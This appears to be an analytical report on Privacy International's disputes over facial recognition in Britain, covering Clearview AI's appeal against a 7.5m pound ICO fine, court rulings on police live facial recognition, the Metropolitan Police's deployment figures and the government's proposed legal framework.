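The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out Clearview's three grounds as described in the written argument of PI, its opponent. Clearview disputes that it monitors behaviour itself, and that its processing is related to its clients' monitoring. It also argues that even if the processing is related, it is exempt because it forms part of a service to foreign states.

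To succeed, Clearview must win on the first of these points and on one of the other two. According to PI, if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors behaviour, "the appeal must be dismissed", because the company does not claim immunity for its own activities.

| Does Clearview itself monitor behaviour? | Is its processing related to its clients' monitoring? | Do its state clients make it exempt? | Result |
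|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Does not matter | Does not matter | Clearview loses |
| No | No | Does not matter | Clearview wins |
| No | Yes | Yes | Clearview wins |
| No | Yes | No | Clearview loses |

The ICO's strongest argument rests on Clearview's own monitoring. Its original notices relied instead on monitoring by Clearview's clients, and it presented Clearview's own monitoring to the First-tier Tribunal only as a secondary case. PI supported the ICO on both kinds of monitoring but concentrated on the exemption, arguing again that state immunity belongs to states, not their suppliers.

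Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The Illinois settlement suggests that it can survive some restrictions. Besides blocking searches, Clearview stopped making templates from images whose metadata linked them to Illinois, and from images on websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. But it estimated in 2022 that only 2% of its images carried location data, so a similar filter for Britain would miss most relevant photographs. Searching for everyone who lives there could force the company to examine or delete far more of its database.

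The threat to the business may matter more later in the case. The Upper Tribunal said proportionality, which includes whether a penalty is too severe for its purpose, was relevant to the notices themselves but not to whether the ICO had the power to issue them.

No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal unless the Supreme Court agrees to hear a further appeal. The tribunal would keep most of its 2022 findings of fact and finally consider the alleged breaches, the fine and the enforcement notice. Clearview would have to show that the penalty should not stand, because the Court of Appeal held in a 2024 case that the burden of proof is on the company appealing.

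If Clearview wins, the fine and the enforcement notice will be cancelled, subject to any further appeal. The effect on other companies would depend on the reason for the ruling. A decision that processing must relate to a company's own monitoring could protect many foreign businesses that supply data to others, including private clients. An exemption based on state clients would cover fewer companies, but it would protect those that PI most wants to bring under the law, which sell surveillance to police and security services. Neither ruling would cancel the fines in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands, because a British court cannot overturn an EU regulator's decision.

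## Privacy International's case against live facial recognition by UK police

Besides its dispute with Clearview, which sells searches to police, PI campaigns against British police using live facial recognition with their own cameras. It wants Parliament to ban the technology, which the courts have so far allowed. Readers can check much of PI's argument against the figures that the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, publishes on its deployments.

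### From a survey of MPs to a call for a ban

In June 2023 Privacy International had the polling company YouGov survey a random sample of 114 of the 650 MPs. It published the results that November in *UK MPs Asleep at the Wheel as Facial Recognition Technology*, which launched a campaign called "The End of Privacy in Public". The campaign urged people to make their MPs find out whether anyone was using facial recognition locally.

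In a survey of MPs, 70% did not know whether facial recognition was in use in their own constituencies, 18% said it was not and 12% said it was, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition still far from a black and white issue in UK*. Britain had no specific law on facial recognition, but 24% of the MPs thought it did and 34% did not know, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MPs Dangerously Uninformed About Facial Recognition*. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about eight percentage points, assuming the MPs who answered were typical of the rest.

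PI also treated a matter of opinion as a test of knowledge. About 35% of the MPs said facial recognition threatened human rights, and almost half said it did not, an answer PI called incorrect. But PI and the police disagree about this, so an MP who sides with the police is not necessarily uninformed.

PI's 2023 article concluded that police should not use such intrusive technology without public consultation and the approval of locally elected representatives. It also promoted an open letter in which 31 organisations called for a ban on the use of live facial recognition by police and companies. When the government consulted on a new law between December 2025 and February 2026, PI asked for an outright ban and for police to stop live use immediately.

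### The argument for prohibition

A live facial recognition system makes a template of every face in view, whether or not the police suspect the person. Privacy International (2026) compares this to taking fingerprints, calls it mass surveillance, and argues that it interferes with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Police may interfere with that right only under a sufficiently clear law, for a legitimate aim and in a proportionate way. Privacy International says proportionality requires the least intrusive measure that would achieve the aim, and concludes that live use in public spaces can never meet this standard.

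British courts apply a slightly looser test, asking whether police could have used something less intrusive without unacceptably compromising their aim, and whether the benefits outweigh the effect on people's rights. PI would therefore need to point to an alternative that finds roughly the same people, but its submission does not name one. PI concentrates on the second question, arguing that the benefit to police is too small to justify scanning so many faces. It notes that police in the south of England scanned more than 400,000 faces and made a handful of arrests, some for shoplifting.

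PI also objects that police have too much freedom over whom to look for. National guidance lets forces put victims and witnesses on watchlists and use photographs from non-police sources. Liberty Investigates found hundreds of children on the lists, some as young as 12, and forces had kept no record of why. PI cites a report that watchlists grew from about 6,500 people in 2020–22 to more than 16,000 in 2025. Larger lists also raise the risk of false matches.

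PI also objects that the technology makes more errors with women and ethnic minorities. It cites 2018 research from the MIT Media Lab, but that study tested software that guesses a person's gender, not software that matches faces. The Met's false alerts are more relevant evidence.

Finally, PI argues that people may avoid protests if cameras can identify them there. It cites *Glukhin v. Russia*, a 2023 case about a man who held a one-person demonstration on the Moscow underground. Police took images of him from social media, then used live facial recognition to find and arrest him days later. The European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. PI does not estimate how many people the cameras deter in Britain, which would be hard to measure because there is no record of who stays away.

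### *Bridges* and the challenge to the Met

The leading British case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a campaigner supported by the civil liberties group Liberty, challenged the force after its cameras scanned him on a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached Article 8, because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. The force had also carried out an inadequate data protection impact assessment and failed to meet its legal duty to consider equality.

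The court did not ban the technology, and it rejected Bridges's argument that the two deployments were disproportionate. It considered the effect on him negligible and said that a negligible effect does not carry more weight because many other people experience it too. This is a serious obstacle for PI, whose argument depends heavily on the number of people scanned. PI's submission uses *Bridges* to criticise watchlists and police safeguards but does not address this part of the judgment.

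A later case challenged the policy that the Met adopted in September 2024. The claimants were Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker. In February 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge had matched Thompson to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Carlo and Thompson argued that the policy still left officers too much discretion.

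Two judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026, according to the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The Met's policy allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations, such as those at major events, or where specific intelligence suggests someone on a watchlist is likely to be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires officers to consider whether a deployment might discourage lawful protest. The judges found that these limits dealt with the faults identified in *Bridges*, and they did not accept that the technology had become materially more intrusive since then.

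The ruling weakens PI's complaint about watchlists, at least in London, but leaves its main argument open because the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) also identifies significant questions that the narrow challenge left unanswered. The judges said the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. This was a comment on how the claimants ran their case, not a finding that the system was free of bias. The claimants planned to appeal, but no appeal ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

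### What the Met's figures show

The Met's 2025 annual report covers the year to September 2025. PI quotes its count of 3,147,436 faces passing the cameras, which may count the same person more than once. The Met ran 203 deployments, which led to 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, and 962 arrests (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*).

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
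|---|---|---|
| How likely is a passing face to cause a false alert? | 10 ÷ 3,147,436 | 0.0003%, or one in 315,000 |
| How likely is an alert to be false? | 10 ÷ 2,077 | 0.5%, or one in 208 |
| How often does an alert lead to an arrest? | 962 ÷ 2,077 | 46% |
| How many faces do the cameras scan per arrest? | 3,147,436 ÷ 962 | About 3,270 |

The Met advertises its rate of false alerts per face scanned, which is a passer-by's chance of being flagged by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert needs the share of alerts that are false, which also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. PI used this second rate in 2023 when it wrote that 96% of matches in the Met's trials from 2016 to 2018 had been false. The Met's results are now far better on that measure too. Neither rate shows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

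More than 1,000 of the alerts were correct but led to no arrest. One reason is that watchlists include people the police want to check, such as registered sex offenders living under court conditions. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions.

PI points out that 549 of the arrests, or 57%, were of people wanted on court warrants. It also says many of the 347 arrests of people wanted by the Met were for lower-level offences such as theft. Courts had already ordered the warrant arrests, which partly addresses the worry about police discretion, but a warrant is little indication of how dangerous someone is. The Met says more than a quarter of all the arrests involved violence against women and girls.

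Whether 3,270 scans are too many for one arrest depends on how serious each scan is. The Met announces deployments in advance, puts up signs, and deletes the template immediately if there is no match. Someone who regards a scan as a trivial intrusion, as the judges in *Bridges* did, will think this many scans a small intrusion for an arrest. PI considers each scan closer to a compulsory fingerprint, and on that view even a perfectly accurate system would be unacceptable.

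Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, assuming the errors were independent. If a quarter were, it would happen about once in 2,400 times. Ten cases can therefore be enough to suggest a real imbalance, though not to measure its size.

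Any racial imbalance in who is flagged could come from police databases rather than the software. PI notes that these databases may contain disproportionately many black people because of past over-policing, which makes innocent black people more likely to be flagged. PI and the Met also disagree about tests by the National Physical Laboratory. PI says the tests confirmed racial inaccuracies, while the Met says they found the system balanced at the thresholds it uses. Both could be right, since differences between groups can appear at looser thresholds and shrink at stricter ones.

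### The case for regulated use

The Met's best argument is that the cameras find people whom other methods have missed. One man arrested at the 2025 carnival had been wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. In Croydon, south London, the cameras found a 36-year-old woman who had been wanted for more than 20 years over an assault in 2004. Less intrusive methods had evidently failed to find her, but she would have been about 14 at the time of the offence, so her arrest is weaker evidence that the cameras remove dangerous people from the streets.

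Officers check each alert before they act on it, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. In the year to September 2025, the system falsely flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none. Thompson's treatment in 2024 shows that the check can fail and that a mistaken stop can be intimidating even without an arrest.

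The Met made the Croydon arrest during a pilot between October 2025 and March 2026, in which it mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, and that the Met made 173 arrests with one false alert. It also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier.

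A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of that fall the cameras caused. Crime may have been falling elsewhere, and specialist officers and neighbourhood teams were on the streets during each operation. The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and crime often falls anyway in places chosen when it is unusually high. One arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours, or roughly 2% of the six months. They might still have reduced crime by removing prolific offenders or deterring others. To find out, the Met would need to compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras.

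In surveys for the mayor's policing office, four in five Londoners backed live facial recognition, and support rose to 85% for uses such as finding serious and violent criminals. That higher figure is for the most popular use, but the Met also uses the technology to arrest people for theft. In research for the ICO, 49% of respondents believed facial recognition might work less well for some demographic groups.

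In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO, PI's ally in the Clearview case, supports responsible police use with effective safeguards. Asress Gikay, a legal academic at Brunel University of London, also favours regulation, which his response to the consultation (2026) presents as a way to improve public safety while protecting rights. He proposes tiered authorisation, with stricter approval for riskier searches of databases held outside law enforcement, and an independent body to set standards and handle complaints. Unlike a ban, these rules can distinguish a search for an abducted child from a search for a shoplifter.

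### What PI's conditions cover

In its submission, PI asks for a ban but also sets out detailed conditions for lawful use. The submission deals mainly with live, retrospective and operator-initiated facial recognition. PI would prohibit live and operator-initiated use, along with "inferential" technology, which supposedly detects emotions or intentions. The conditions must therefore apply to retrospective searches, though PI does not say so explicitly. But some conditions, such as publishing where and when each deployment took place, seem better suited to live cameras.

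The conditions would greatly restrict retrospective searches, of which UK police ran 85,158 in 2022, according to PI. Police could search only to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to identify suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge would have to approve each use in advance, or within 48 hours in an emergency.

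PI took the permitted purposes from the EU's AI Act, which lists them as exceptions to its ban on police use of live facial recognition. PI would apply the EU's rules for live cameras to searches of stored photographs, and ban live cameras even in emergencies where the EU allows them. PI's ban on live cameras is the hardest part of its position to defend, because a live camera might be the quickest way to find a kidnapper who is still on the move. Liberty, which supported Bridges, prefers a model based on the EU law, with limited purposes and independent authorisation.

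### The government's plan

The government announced its proposals on 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

| Issue | PI's demand | Government announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Live use | Prohibit it | Allow it where officers believe wanted people could be present |
| Approval | A judge, in advance except in emergencies | No judicial approval mentioned |
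| Databases | No private databases such as Clearview's; a judge to approve searches of government ones | No specific limits mentioned |
| Protests | No identifying protesters or collecting information on them | No specific limits mentioned |
| Oversight | Independent body that can investigate complaints and impose penalties | Independent watchdog that can seek a court injunction against a force |
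| Bias | No use if the risk of discrimination cannot be mitigated | Rigorous independent testing |

The two are closest on oversight. PI does not want the watchdog to authorise searches, because the watchdog would later have to review its own decisions. The government also plans a statutory code of practice for police, which could fill some of the gaps in the table, and a separate code for businesses.

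PI had complained in February that ministers were promising a fivefold increase in live facial recognition vans, to 50, while still consulting on the law. It feared the new framework would become a "rubber stamp". The November announcement also mentioned £11 million to triple the number of vans. No response from PI to the November proposals had been reported by early December.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supported the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but said it lacked detail on how the law would define necessity and proportionality and on whether the watchdog would have enough resources. He had seen police forces use live facial recognition in different ways, so the High Court's approval of the Met's policy may not settle whether other forces' practices are lawful.

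EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government intends to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, which would cover police and other public bodies in England and Wales. Ministers had not put the bill before Parliament when Webster commented on 17 November. Three days later, Big Brother Watch (2026) responded to news that 100 Met officers were testing operator-initiated facial recognition on London's streets, another use that PI wants the law to prohibit. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced that MPs would examine whether new police technologies, including live facial recognition, were delivering the intended benefits.
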